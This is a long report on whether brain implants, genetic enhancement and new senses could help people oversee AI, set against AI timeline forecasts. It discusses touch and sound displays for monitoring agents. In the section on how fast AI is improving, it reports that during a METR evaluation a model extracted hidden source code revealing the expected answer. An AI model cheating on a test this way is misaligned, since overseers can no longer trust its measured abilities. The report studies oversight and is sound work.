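Active nerve cells need more blood, so ultrasound can detect their activity indirectly, by bouncing sound waves off red blood cells to find where the flow has changed. *Applications of functional ultrasound brain-computer interfaces in neurological diseases* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the method can distinguish points about 0.1 millimetres apart, but blood flow takes 1–2 seconds to respond. The method may therefore suit slow signals, such as a change in attention, better than rapid ones such as speech. Merge's molecules might avoid the delay if they responded directly to nerve activity, but the company has not shown this in people. Zhang also notes that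 it is unclear whether long-term exposure to ultrasound is safe.

The skull distorts sound waves, so the clearest images come from people with part of the skull removed. Avvenire's *Ecografie e ultrasuoni* (2026) says that Merge is leaning towards hardware under the skull, and that solid results are realistically more than a decade away. The start-up Aleph is trying to leave the skull intact. Its *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026) presents a detailed image of a living person's blood vessels, taken through the bone, but Aleph has yet to show that it can decode thoughts this way.

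### Do people think at 10 bits per second?

Musk's case for implants is that fingers are too slow to express what the brain can think. Zheng and Meister argue in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024) that thought itself is slow. They estimate that human behaviour carries about 10 bits per second, whatever the task.

Their estimate for typing starts with an advanced typist, who produces 120 words a minute, or 2 words a second. English is so predictable that readers can often guess the next letter, so each character carries only about 1 bit of information. A random letter would carry 4.7. With 5 characters to a word, the rate is:

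2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second

The same formula allows a rough comparison with the implants. It ignores errors, so it flatters the less accurate ones.

| Activity | Words per minute | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Clear spoken presentation | 160 | 13 |
| Advanced typist | 120 | 10 |
| Neuralink's speech implant (company claim) | 75 | 6.3 |
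| Speech implant, Willett and colleagues | 62 | 5.2 |
| Speech implant, Card and colleagues | 32 | 2.7 |
| Typing with imagined finger movements | 22 | 1.8 |

The speed of people's fingers and mouths might limit how fast they can express information, so Zheng and Meister also looked at tasks that separate taking in information from acting on it. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. The cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ possible arrangements, so specifying one takes about 65 bits. One record holder studied the cube for 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits per second. A champion who memorised a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds took in 17.7 bits per second.

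The senses collect far more information than people express through behaviour. A cone cell in the eye can transmit about 270 bits per second, and the 6 million cones in one eye together transmit about 1.6 billion. Zheng and Meister therefore put the ratio at about 100 million to one. They suggest that Musk use a telephone instead of an implant, because they predict that his brain would communicate with a computer through the implant at about 10 bits per second.

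The size of that ratio depends on where one measures the inflow. Zheng and Meister estimate that the optic nerve, which carries signals from the eye to the brain, has a capacity of at most 100 million bits per second. Measuring there would cut the ratio by at least a factor of 10, but it would still be enormous.

The figure of 10 bits per second is also only a rough average. Zheng and Meister's list includes 28–45 bits per second for reading and 39 for speech in 17 languages, though the speech figure was calculated differently. "Tens of bits per second" would be a safer claim, and would still leave people millions of times slower than their eyes.

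The neuroscientists Sauerbrei and Pruszynski raise a more serious objection. They argue that the limit seems to apply to deliberate thought but not to the unconscious control of movement, which in their view carries most of the information a person processes. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) summarises their argument. If they are right, Zheng and Meister have measured only part of what the brain does, but it is the part that matters for someone reading an AI's plan or deciding whether to approve it.

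Matt Angle, whose company Paradromics makes medical implants, accepts in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces* that behaviour may carry only 10–50 bits per second, but argues that implants still need to record in great detail. He compares them to a speed camera, which needs a sharp picture to read a number plate of only a few characters. He also points out that people want to see and move for themselves, even if a spoken description or a robot would pass on the same facts. These are good arguments for better medical implants, but they do not suggest that implants would make healthy people think faster.

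Jiang leaves open the possibility that people have a faster internal stream of ideas that speech and typing cannot express. Existing measurements rely on ordinary human behaviour, so they cannot rule it out. An implant could test this if it let people compose original text faster than they can speak, without losing quality. So far no implant has matched ordinary speech.

### Would faster output improve thinking?

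The number of signals an implant records is different from the amount a person can say with it. Paradromics reports in *Think Fast* that its device can transfer more than 200 bits per second, which describes the device's capacity. Jiang argues that a person still has to form a thought, choose it and confirm that it is what they mean, and that more electrodes do little to speed up these steps.

Confirmation matters more when a decoder can read words that people don't intend to say. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (2025), Kunz, Krasa and colleagues decoded imagined sentences with up to 74% accuracy. They also tested a password that users had to imagine before the decoder would start. Safeguards like this protect privacy, but if users also have to approve each sentence, they communicate more slowly.

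Output takes up only part of the time in most intellectual work. If someone who checks an AI's code spends 10% of their time typing, an instant connection to the computer could save at most 10% of their time. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people who caught a hidden defect spent a larger share of their time not typing. Faster output also wouldn't let people follow more than one train of thought at a time. Zheng and Meister note that even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one by one.

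Very fast output might still help indirectly by letting people try more versions of a plan, much as Engelbart hoped easier redrafting would help writers. But most people can already speak faster than they type, and dictation software has not clearly improved its users' thinking.

A BCI might do more for attention than for speed. Jiang lists fatigue, lapses of attention and the brain's error signals among the things a detailed recording could reveal. An implant that warned a tired reviewer to take a break could improve oversight without sending any thoughts to the computer. But it would have to work much better than an eye-tracking camera or a shorter shift to justify surgery.

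### Memory implants

The most direct attempts to improve thinking with implants target memory. In *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*, Hampson, Song and colleagues (2018) worked with epilepsy patients whose doctors had already implanted electrodes to find the source of their seizures. The electrodes were in the hippocampus, a part of the brain that helps form memories.

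The patients saw an image and, after a short delay, had to pick it out from several others. The researchers recorded activity in one area of the hippocampus and built a mathematical model that predicted how a connected area would respond when a patient successfully stored an image. They then stimulated the connected area with the predicted pattern while the patient looked at a new image. Stimulation improved performance by 37% on this task and by 35% on a later test of whether patients recognised the images.

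These gains are relative, so if a patient had remembered 50% of the images without stimulation, a 37% improvement would raise that to 68.5%. There were also few patients. Epilepsy often damages memory, so the implant may have partly restored a lost ability.

Ezzyat, Wanda and colleagues (2018) used a simpler method in *Closed-loop stimulation of temporal cortex rescues functional networks and improves memory*. Twenty-five epilepsy patients learned lists of words while a decoder predicted from their brain activity when they were likely to forget a word. Stimulating the side of the brain at those moments raised the chance of recall by 15%. The stimulation is meant only to move the brain out of a poor state for learning, so it doesn't require decoding what the memory contains, and it would probably help less when the brain is already working well.

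In *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall of stimulus features and categories* (2024), Roeder, She and colleagues gave 14 epilepsy patients patterns of brain stimulation meant to represent categories of image, such as animals or buildings. Memory changed noticeably in about 22% of the combinations of patient and category, sometimes for the worse. Changes were more common in patients with poor memory who received stimulation on both sides of the brain.

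Better recall would help an overseer who has to remember details from thousands of pages, though a searchable file already provides much of that help. These experiments also tested memory for images and short lists over minutes or hours. Nobody has shown that such an implant helps a healthy person learn a difficult subject or reason about it.

### Extra connections inside one brain

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen doubts that connecting a brain to a computer would do much for creative or philosophical thinking, because programmers do not know what the computer should compute to help the brain. He is more interested in connecting brain tissue to other brain tissue. Electrodes would read signals in one region, and a wire would carry them to electrodes that write them into a distant region. The nerve cells might then learn to use the new link.

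His argument starts from white matter, the long insulated fibres that connect distant parts of the brain. It makes up about half of the human brain but only about a tenth of a rodent's. White matter uses a lot of space and energy, so long-distance communication is presumably valuable. Artificial wires could be faster and thinner than these fibres.

The proposal would avoid Zheng and Meister's objection to faster output, because it aims to change how the brain thinks. But the difference between humans and rodents does not show that more links would help a human adult, whose brain developed without them. Extra links could also be dangerous. Surgeons sometimes cut the fibres between the two halves of the brain to stop epileptic seizures from spreading.

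Benson-Tilsen guesses that a major effect on problem-solving would need more than 1 million connections, compared with fewer than 10,000 in current implants. Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes, so reaching 1 million would take about ten doublings. The gap is even wider because each artificial link needs a working electrode at both ends. He also notes that electrodes tend to kill nerve cells where they go in, which would matter much more with a thousand times as many electrodes.

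No experiment supports the figure of 1 million artificial links. One optic nerve has about 1 million fibres, and the main bundle between the two halves of the brain has roughly 200 million. A million links would therefore add little to the brain's own wiring, so the number needed could be much higher, though it could also be lower if the links joined the right places.

### Linked brains and grafted neurons

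Brain-computer interfaces could also connect two people's brains. Benson-Tilsen thinks this might need about 10,000 connections, a hundred times fewer than linking regions within one brain. He considers it worth trying because it may soon be feasible, but he is not sure it would make anyone much better at philosophical problems.

Early experiments did not involve surgery. In *BrainNet* (2019), Rajesh Rao and his colleagues tested five groups of three people on a game similar to Tetris. Two people could see the whole screen and decided whether the falling block should turn. Electrodes on their scalps picked up their answers, and magnetic pulses passed these to the third person, who saw a flash of light for "rotate" and none for "don't rotate". The groups were right about 81% of the time. Each message carried at most one bit, and the senders could have conveyed it faster by speaking.

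Any future direct link between brains will have to compete with conversation, which already conveys ideas and lets people question what they hear. It would be more useful if it carried things that are hard to put into words, such as an expert's sense that something in a plan looks wrong. But the expert's brain activity might mean nothing to the other person, and it is unclear how much training would fix that.

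The last proposal is to grow more than 100 million nerve cells, or the stem cells that produce them, and transplant them into the brain. Smaller transplants have already been tried as treatments for brain damage. A hundred million cells would be only about 0.1% of the brain's total, but their number matters less than whether they form useful connections.

One reader of Benson-Tilsen's overview, who had spent several years researching ways to increase intelligence, thought he had underestimated this problem. New connections that form after a brain injury sometimes make the patient worse, and the reader argued that wrongly connected cells are a bigger problem than too few cells. Another reader suggested growing the cells in a dish and connecting them to the brain through an implant, so that researchers could replace a batch that did not work. This would require both useful brain tissue grown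 in a laboratory and a much better implant.

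## Can people be given new senses, and would these help them monitor AI?

Devices can also expand what people can perceive. Researchers have given people a sense of magnetic north and shown them a colour that ordinary light cannot produce. A similar device might let an overseer feel or hear what an AI system is doing while looking at something else. There appears to be no published study of overseeing AI through touch or sound, so the evidence comes from other uses, mainly in medicine and network security.

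### Restoring, replacing and adding senses

Restoring a sense means getting information to the brain despite damage to a sense organ such as the eye or ear. Cochlear implants do this for people with hearing loss by connecting a sound processor to the auditory nerve. Sensory substitution passes the information through a different sense. In 1969 Paul Bach-y-Rita and his colleagues reported that blind people could learn to recognise and locate objects with a device that turned images into touch. Sensory augmentation adds a sense that humans don't naturally have.

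Some of the best recent evidence that sight can be restored comes from *Vision Restoration with the PRIMA System in Geographic Atrophy Due to AMD* (Holz, Le Mer and colleagues, 2025), which reports tests of an implant in people with advanced macular degeneration. The disease destroys the light-sensitive cells at the centre of the retina. A camera on a pair of glasses films the scene, and the glasses project it as infrared light onto a 2-millimetre-wide chip under the retina. The chip's 378 pixels turn the light into electrical pulses that stimulate the surviving nerve cells.

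Surgeons implanted the chip in 38 people, whose average age was 79. A year later the researchers could test 32 of them, and 26 could read at least 10 more letters on an eye chart than before the operation. The average gain was about 25 letters. Participants could use the device's zoom, which magnifies up to 12 times. Without it, their vision through the implant averaged about 20/417, meaning they had to be 20 feet from a letter that someone with normal sight could read from 417 feet.

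The trial had no control group, and the company behind the implant helped fund it and analysed the data. Nineteen people had 26 serious complications between them, most of which cleared up within two months. Participants' questionnaire answers showed no change in how much poor sight affected their lives, though the questionnaire may not have been sensitive enough for people who see so little. In May 2026, Swetlitz, Rai and Tong reported that PRIMA was still awaiting approval for sale and could show only black and white. The implant lets some people read again, but its 378 pixels would not improve healthy sight.

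### Learning to feel north

People learn a new signal most easily when it changes in a regular way as they move. Suppose a belt vibrates on whichever side of the waist faces north. When the wearer turns 90 degrees to the right, the vibration moves 90 degrees to the left. After enough turns, the brain can predict the change, and the wearer may start to notice which way is north instead of the buzzing. Psychologists call these regularities sensorimotor contingencies. One theory holds that all conscious perception depends on mastering them, and that people can master them only by moving and acting.

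König, Schumann and colleagues (2016), in *Learning New Sensorimotor Contingencies*, tested whether people can gain a new sense by wearing the feelSpace belt, which has 30 vibrating elements and a compass. Nine people wore it all their waking hours for seven weeks and spent about an hour and a half a day exploring outdoors. Five others did the same outdoor training without a belt. Eight of the nine wearers reported a new sense of space, and one reported using the signal without being aware of it. The wearers' dreaming (REM) sleep also increased on the first night, as it often does when people learn a physical skill.

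The belt did not clearly improve their navigation. In one test, participants walked a winding path while remembering numbers and then tried to return to the start. Neither group improved significantly. The paths were only about 20 metres long, so people may have managed with their sense of balance alone. The test also had only 14 participants, too few to reveal a modest benefit.

A larger study did find a benefit. Schmidt, König and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Spatial Knowledge Acquisition through Sensory Augmentation*, trained 27 people with the belt for six weeks and compared them with 26 who had no belt and no training. Both groups explored a virtual town for two and a half hours before taking four tests:

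| Test | Advantage of the belt group (difference in medians) | Belt during the test |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing north | 80° smaller error | Off |
| Pointing to a building | 10° smaller error | On |
| Putting a building back in its place | 8° smaller error in direction, 22 metres in distance | On |
| Finding the way to a building | 44 seconds faster | On |

The large difference in pointing north is unsurprising, because nobody had told the control group where north was. The other effects were small. The belt group had also spent weeks paying attention to directions, so it is unclear how much of the effects came from the signal and how much from the practice. The study's statistical tests treated thousands of answers from 53 people as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

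### Infrared and a new colour

A new signal can also go directly into the brain. In 2013, researchers at Duke University reported that rats could learn to perceive infrared light through an implant in the brain area that handles touch. *Cortical Neuroprosthesis Merges Visible and Invisible Light Without Impairing Native Sensory Function* (Thomson, Zea and colleagues, 2017) notes that rats with such implants took about four days to learn to choose between four options by infrared. When the signals went to the visual area instead, rats that had already learned a similar task with visible light typically succeeded on the first day. The rats seem to have reused that skill, which suggests that a new sense is easier to learn when it resembles a familiar one.

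In 2025 Ma and colleagues described contact lenses that let people see near-infrared light without surgery by converting it into visible light. *Multispectral infrared-to-full-color upconversion expanding human vision* describes a converter that might one day work inside the eye. In a laboratory test, it turned infrared into enough blue light to activate nerve cells that carried a light-sensitive protein. The infrared was about ten times as intense as full sunlight, so the device is far from being able to reveal faint infrared in an everyday scene.

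*Novel color via stimulation of individual photoreceptors at population scale* (Fong, Doyle and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers controlled individual cells in the retina to create a new colour. The eye has three kinds of cone cell, which respond best to long, medium and short wavelengths. Any natural light that excites the medium cones also excites at least one of the other kinds. The researchers mapped 1,000 to 2,000 cones in each participant's eye, tracked the eye's tiny movements, and aimed laser pulses at the medium cones alone.

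Five people made 222 colour matches in the experiments. They described the new colour, which the researchers called "olo", as an extremely intense blue-green. They had to add white to it before it matched the purest natural blue-green, which is good evidence that it lay outside the normal range. When the researchers deliberately aimed the pulses at the wrong cells, the effect disappeared. The colour filled a patch less than one degree wide, and participants had to keep looking at a point beside it.

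Neither ability has an obvious use in AI oversight. Seeing infrared light would not reveal an AI system's plans, so designers would have to choose which data to turn into a signal. An extra colour could mark one more category on a screen, but existing colours and symbols can already do that.

### Do sound and touch help operators?

Anaesthetists already monitor patients partly by ear. *Are Anesthesiology Providers Good Guessers?* explains that a pulse oximeter plays a tone with each heartbeat, at a pitch that rises and falls with the oxygen level in the blood. An anaesthetist can hear a change in either while looking at the patient.

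Vibration can help too. *A Meta-Analysis of Vibrotactile and Visual Information Displays for Improving Task Performance* (Prewett, Elliott and colleagues, 2012) combined 45 studies and found that people performed better when vibration cues were added to a task or to existing visual cues. *When to use vibrotactile displays?* (2022) found that vibration worked better than a visual display for alerts, or when people had something else to look at. It found little evidence of a difference between vibration and sound. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from using a sense that is not already busy.

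The displays can be very simple. *Augmenting Critical Care Patient Monitoring Using Wearable Technology* describes two vibrating motors on the forearm that produce six patterns, one for each rise or fall of 10, 20 or 30% in a single measurement. Six patterns carry at most 2.6 bits, which is enough to signal a change but not its cause.

A better screen can also help people notice changes. *Human-centered visualization technologies for patient monitoring are the future* reports a study in which 38 anaesthetists saw monitors only in their peripheral vision. When the display showed the patient as an avatar, the median number of vital-sign changes they identified rose from 3 to 12 in one scenario and from 3 to 8 in another. A touch or sound display for monitoring AI would have to compete with well-designed visual displays as well as with long blocks of text.

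Network security is closer to AI oversight, because analysts look for harmful activity in more data than they can read. In *Hearing Attacks in Network Data*, Axon, Happa and colleagues (2019) turned network traffic into music, with each note representing a packet of data. Heavier traffic made the music faster, each instrument stood for a type of traffic, and an unfamiliar address made a note clash with the others.

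Thirty computer science and security researchers listened for four kinds of attack or failure. Before training, having heard only 30 seconds of normal traffic, they caught 110 of 120. Nine of the ten they missed were lost connections, which made notes disappear instead of adding strange ones. After training, they caught all 120 and identified the type correctly 114 times. They usually responded within about three seconds, or six for a lost connection.

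They also raised roughly 20 false alarms after training. If each recording lasted three minutes, that would be about 13 false alarms per listener per hour, or more than 100 in an eight-hour shift. Real operators would probably become more cautious about raising alarms, but they might then miss more attacks. Participants had no other tasks while listening, and the study did not compare sound with a screen.

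Direct comparisons have had mixed results. Axon and colleagues cite one experiment in which sound did not help people search for particular packets, and another in which scientists found unusual patterns in astronomical data more easily with sound than with visual displays alone. Sound may be better for noticing that something has changed than for finding a specific item.

### What could an overseer feel?

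A vibrating belt could let an overseer feel what a group of AI agents is doing. The position of the vibration could show the type of activity, such as reading files, running code or using the internet, and its strength could show how often the agents do it. After a few weeks of wearing the belt, the overseer might notice a burst of internet use without looking up from other work.

Security practitioners suggested similar uses for sound in *Sonification in security operations centres* (2018). One proposed listening once an hour to check whether the network sounded the same as on previous days. Others discussed playing old recordings at high speed to find the few minutes worth investigating. Similar methods could help people monitoring AI cope with the volume of output and with lapses of attention. They would not make difficult reasoning easier to understand, and people already see far more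 than they can act on.

Feeling an AI agent's activity would also differ from feeling north through a compass belt, because the belt's signal changes whenever the wearer turns, while the agent's activity does not depend on how its overseer moves. Designers could partly make up for this by letting overseers pause the agent or change its instructions and feel how the signal changes. That might help people learn the signal, though nobody seems to have tested it.

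Researchers are also developing new visual displays for monitoring agents. *AdaLens* (2026), for example, presents an agent's long data analysis as an interactive storyline. A useful trial of touch or sound displays would plant hidden faults in agents' work and compare overseers who had these displays with others who had a well-designed screen or an automatic alarm. It would need to count false alarms as well as the faults people caught.

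### Knowing what the signal means

A new sense can reveal a fault only if the fault changes the data that drives the signal. Axon and colleagues chose attacks that their system could make audible, and left out those that show up only in the contents of a packet. Subtle flaws in an AI agent's code could go unnoticed for the same reason. The agent might open the same files and run the same number of tests as one that writes good code, so a belt that signals those activities would feel normal.

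Overseers also need to learn what normal behaviour feels like. *Sonification of Network Traffic Flow for Monitoring and Situational Awareness* (2017) explains that listeners must learn how a network usually behaves before they can recognise a departure from it. Normal behaviour is harder to learn for a general-purpose agent, which may write code in the morning and book travel in the afternoon. A change in the vibration could mean a fault or just a new task.

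The source of the data also matters. *Structural and Representational Agency in LLM-Driven Timbre Generation and Interpolation* (2026) examines music software in which a language model designs a sound and predicts its qualities from the written request. The software displays these predictions as if they were measurements of the sound, so they can be wrong without any sign of an error. A belt driven by an AI's own estimate of its confidence or honesty would have the same weakness. Logs that a separate program records would be safer, though they would show only what the agent did, not why.

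People can hear a signal clearly and still misinterpret it. Six of the 30 trained listeners in Axon and colleagues' study heard a port scan, in which an attacker looks for a way in, and mistook it for an attempt to overwhelm the network with traffic. They knew something was wrong but could have chosen the wrong response.

If designers already know which pattern reveals a fault, they can usually program an alarm to detect it, so the overseer does not need a new sense. Touch or sound would be most useful for faults that change the data in ways nobody has thought to program for but a practised person can still notice. Axon and colleagues found that untrained listeners could notice some network attacks by sound. It is not known whether dangerous behaviour by an AI would stand out in the same way.

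## Could enhancement arrive in time, and could enhanced people compete with AI?

Today's enhancement methods have small effects, and methods that might have large effects do not exist yet. The value of these stronger methods for controlling AI depends on whether strongly enhanced people are ready to work before ordinary people can no longer control AI. Even if they were ready in time, they would have to compete with AI systems, which companies can copy and improve much faster.

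### A timetable for each method

Before an enhancement can improve oversight, researchers have to make it work, test it on people and get it approved. Enough people then have to use it and learn the job. The table gives rough dates, counted from the end of 2026, for the first enhanced people to start work.

| Method | Remaining science | Trials and approval | From treatment to starting work | Earliest date | Possible gain |
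|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing stimulants | None | Already approved for patients | Hours | Now | Small and temporary |
| Choosing among ordinary embryos | None for a small gain | Companies already sell it | 21–26 years | 2047–2052 | About 6 IQ points |
| Strong genetic methods | 5–10 years with ample funding | Unknown, and left out of the date | 21–26 years | 2052–2062 | 30–50 points in theory |
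| Gene editing in the adult brain | Unknown | About 10 years | Months to a few years | After 2036 | Unknown |
| Implants that improve thinking | Unknown | About 10 years | Months to a few years | After 2036 | Unknown |

The dates for the two adult methods at the bottom are lower limits. Neither method appears to be ready for human trials, and new treatments often take about ten years to get from a first human trial to approval. Even a method that was ready for trials today would probably not be available until after 2036.

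### Waiting for children to grow up

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen estimates that with $200 million to $1 billion in funding, researchers could plausibly develop strong genetic enhancement in 5 to 10 years. The enhanced children would then have to grow up before they could help oversee AI.

| Stage | Fast case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|
| Development | 5 years | 10 years |
| Fertilisation and pregnancy | 1 year | 1 year |
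| Childhood, education and training | 20 years | 25 years |
| First cohort ready for research | 2052 | 2062 |

A few exceptionally able children finish university in their mid-teens. If some of the enhanced children did the same and started research at 15, the date in the fast case would be earlier, in 2047.

Enhancement may well take longer than Benson-Tilsen estimates, because nobody has committed the money and his estimate covers only the technical work. He expects regulatory obstacles and slow uptake at first. Safety testing is also unusually slow for this method. Researchers can often judge a drug within months, but they cannot be sure that a genetic change leads to a healthy adult until a child with that change has grown up.

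One of Benson-Tilsen's readers therefore expected society to wait for a lightly modified generation to grow up before allowing larger changes. The reader estimated that the whole process would take about 50 years, until roughly 2076, but called this a wild guess. Benson-Tilsen replied that there is a substantial chance that genetic methods will have enough time, because advanced AI may take longer than many people expect.

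The first cohorts would also be small. Suppose 1,000 children a year are born to average parents and gain 50 IQ points, so their average IQ is 150 with the usual spread. About 48 of them would score above 175. On the normal curve, roughly 2,300 of the 8 billion people alive today score that high, so ten years of births would raise the number by about a fifth. Many of those children would choose careers unrelated to AI. Clinics would have to treat far more families, or achieve larger gains, to produce a big group of safety researchers.

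### Faster routes for adults

A method that worked on today's AI safety researchers could save more than 20 years. Benson-Tilsen thinks that brain implants, or molecules that send signals to brain cells, could in theory be much faster than genetic methods.

Nobody knows how much research remains. If Benson-Tilsen's guess of a million connections is right, the number of connections in an implant needs to double about ten more times. That would take until about 2046 at one doubling every two years, or 2036 at one a year, and clinical trials would add more time.

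Healthy adults would probably have to wait until doctors had used such a treatment on patients for years. A few might persuade a doctor to treat them earlier, which could produce a handful of enhanced researchers but only weak evidence about whether the treatment had worked.

### How fast AI is improving

METR measures AI progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete. Its researchers time people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimate the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. In the original measurements, this length doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that rate, models would go from eight-hour tasks to tasks that take a working year, about 2,000 hours, in eight doublings, or 32 months. This is well under the five years in Benson-Tilsen's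 fastest case.

This extrapolation assumes that the trend will continue and that the tasks represent real work, and there are reasons to doubt both. Newer models are also hard to measure. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the result depended heavily on how the researchers treated cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The full title of METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also states that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

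The update included longer tasks and more tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but that models did worse on judgement than on coding. METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results matter because Benson-Tilsen and others think alignment depends on philosophical problems.

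Ramez Naam objects more broadly in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that tests favour clear-cut tasks that a computer can mark, whereas real work is messier. Inside OpenAI, the length of the research tasks that AI completed with 80% reliability grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's chart predicts.

A test of professional work supports the same conclusion. *GDPx* (2026), by Kan, Megalaa and Patel, describes a test of long tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, finance and law, on which the best model scored 12%. All the models scored zero in law, according to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*. Safety filters blocked some of the tasks and lowered the leading scores, so the test somewhat understates what the models can do.

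### Forecasts of when AI will overtake people

The fastest forecasts leave no time for strong enhancement of any kind. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Roughly, this means a company would rather rely on AI alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

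Their most important evidence is METR's 11-week investigation of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the speedup to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, and found no sign of a bottleneck that would soon stop the speedup.

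Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat reports in *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and noted its finding that AI cannot yet, on its own, make the most important contributions to training a model.

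Other forecasters moved in the same direction after the investigation, but less far. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, estimates about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year, according to HeadTopics' *「1年以内に超知能誕生の確率は3分の1」 OpenAI財団理事が開発の一時停止を提言*.

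These forecasts are unstable. In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, the group behind Lifland and colleagues' forecast, moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August, his colleague Brendan Halstead gave that milestone a 60% chance by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035, according to the AI Futures Project. Three months later, the whole group expected AI more advanced than an automated coder in 2027. New evidence could make the dates later just as quickly.

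In the slowest prominent forecast, a panel surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute in spring 2026 gave a median date of 2050 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), assuming it arrives before 2100. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, gives the panel's demanding definition of AGI as AI that outperforms the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical work and costs no more than five times as much as a person. Lee contrasts this with another well-known report that predicts "AGI 2027" without defining AGI.

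Even the panel's median is two years before 2052, the earliest date for strong genetic enhancement with full funding. The panel's forecast may also be too slow. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with the progress of the previous 18 months. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on political events, and the general public underestimated AI the most. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Results from 18 months are weak evidence about 2050, but they are a reason not to rely on the slow forecast alone.

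### Would a halt buy enough time?

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that enhancement would lose a race against AI. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on their book's website, they say it is not "a plan that can run alongside AI development". They argue that even people well beyond Einstein's level probably could not solve alignment under the pressure of an arms race. They have in mind a large number of enhanced researchers working for years or decades, which is why they want to stop the development of superintelligence first.

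By Benson-Tilsen's estimate, the halt would have to last 26 to 36 years before the first cohort could start work. If those researchers then needed ten years to solve alignment, the halt would have to last until sometime between 2062 and 2072. A five-year halt would be far too short for the genetic route, though it might help adult methods a little.

Countries can keep agreements for that long. The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons has been in force since 1970, but India, Pakistan and North Korea have all tested weapons since then. A halt on superintelligence might fail after a single violation. It would also become harder to enforce as chips got cheaper and researchers found ways to train powerful systems with less computing power.

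Political support for even a modest slowdown is mixed. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary slowdown, and that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI backed the call while President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed it. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, because they think companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher. They would therefore want a pause even if nobody were working on enhancement.

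A halt long enough for enhancement would also give ordinary researchers several more decades to work, which might make enhancement unnecessary. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that these researchers might still fail, because people are poor at telling a real solution from one that only feels right. They compare today's researchers with alchemists, who often fooled themselves in this way.

### Could AI speed up the biology?

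Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that AI built for biotechnology could speed up development of the treatments, but they don't estimate by how much.

If AI made the development of genetic methods ten times faster, it would take 6 to 12 months instead of 5 to 10 years. But pregnancy, childhood and training would still take 21 to 26 years, so the first cohort would be ready between about 2047 and 2053. The whole process would be only 17–25% shorter.

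AI could do more for methods of enhancing adults, where most of the delay comes from unsolved science. It might find a safer way to get gene editors into the brain or work out which connections an implant should make. Trials would still take time, because a side effect that appears five years after treatment takes five years to detect unless researchers find a reliable earlier sign of it.

A narrow AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins is useful and probably no threat to human control. But an AI that could work out by itself how to improve the human brain might be close to the kind of system that enhanced people are supposed to make safe. Some people would prefer to build safe AI first and use it to develop enhancement. That could be a good way to get enhancement, but it would come too late to help make AI safe.

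### Is faster enhancement still worth paying for?

Benson-Tilsen answers the timing objection by arguing that nobody knows when dangerous AI will arrive. Even if enhancement is 40 to 50 years away, getting it ten years sooner would help if AI reaches the critical stage during those ten years.

Suppose there is a 15% chance that the critical stage falls within those ten years, and that enhanced people would prevent a disaster in a tenth of such cases. Speeding up enhancement would then reduce the risk of disaster by 1.5 percentage points (0.15 × 0.10). Someone who accepts the fast forecasts might put the chance at 1% instead of 15%, which would reduce the benefit to 0.1 percentage points.

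Both inputs are guesses, but the argument is sound. It supports some investment in enhancement by people who think AI may develop slowly, but it doesn't justify delaying other safety work that could help sooner. Whether $1 billion is reasonable depends on what else the money could achieve.

### Brains against software

If enhanced people did arrive, they would compete with AI under very unequal conditions.

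| | Enhanced people | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Each person has to grow up and learn separately | A company can run as many copies as its computers allow |
| Speed | Nerve signals travel at up to about 120 metres a second | Signals in chips and cables travel over a million times faster |
| Cost | Treatment, education and wages | Training once, then computing for each task |
| Improvement cycle | At least 20 years per generation for genetic methods | Months |
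| Physical ceiling | A brain that fits in a skull and runs on about 20 watts | The supply of chips, electricity and money |

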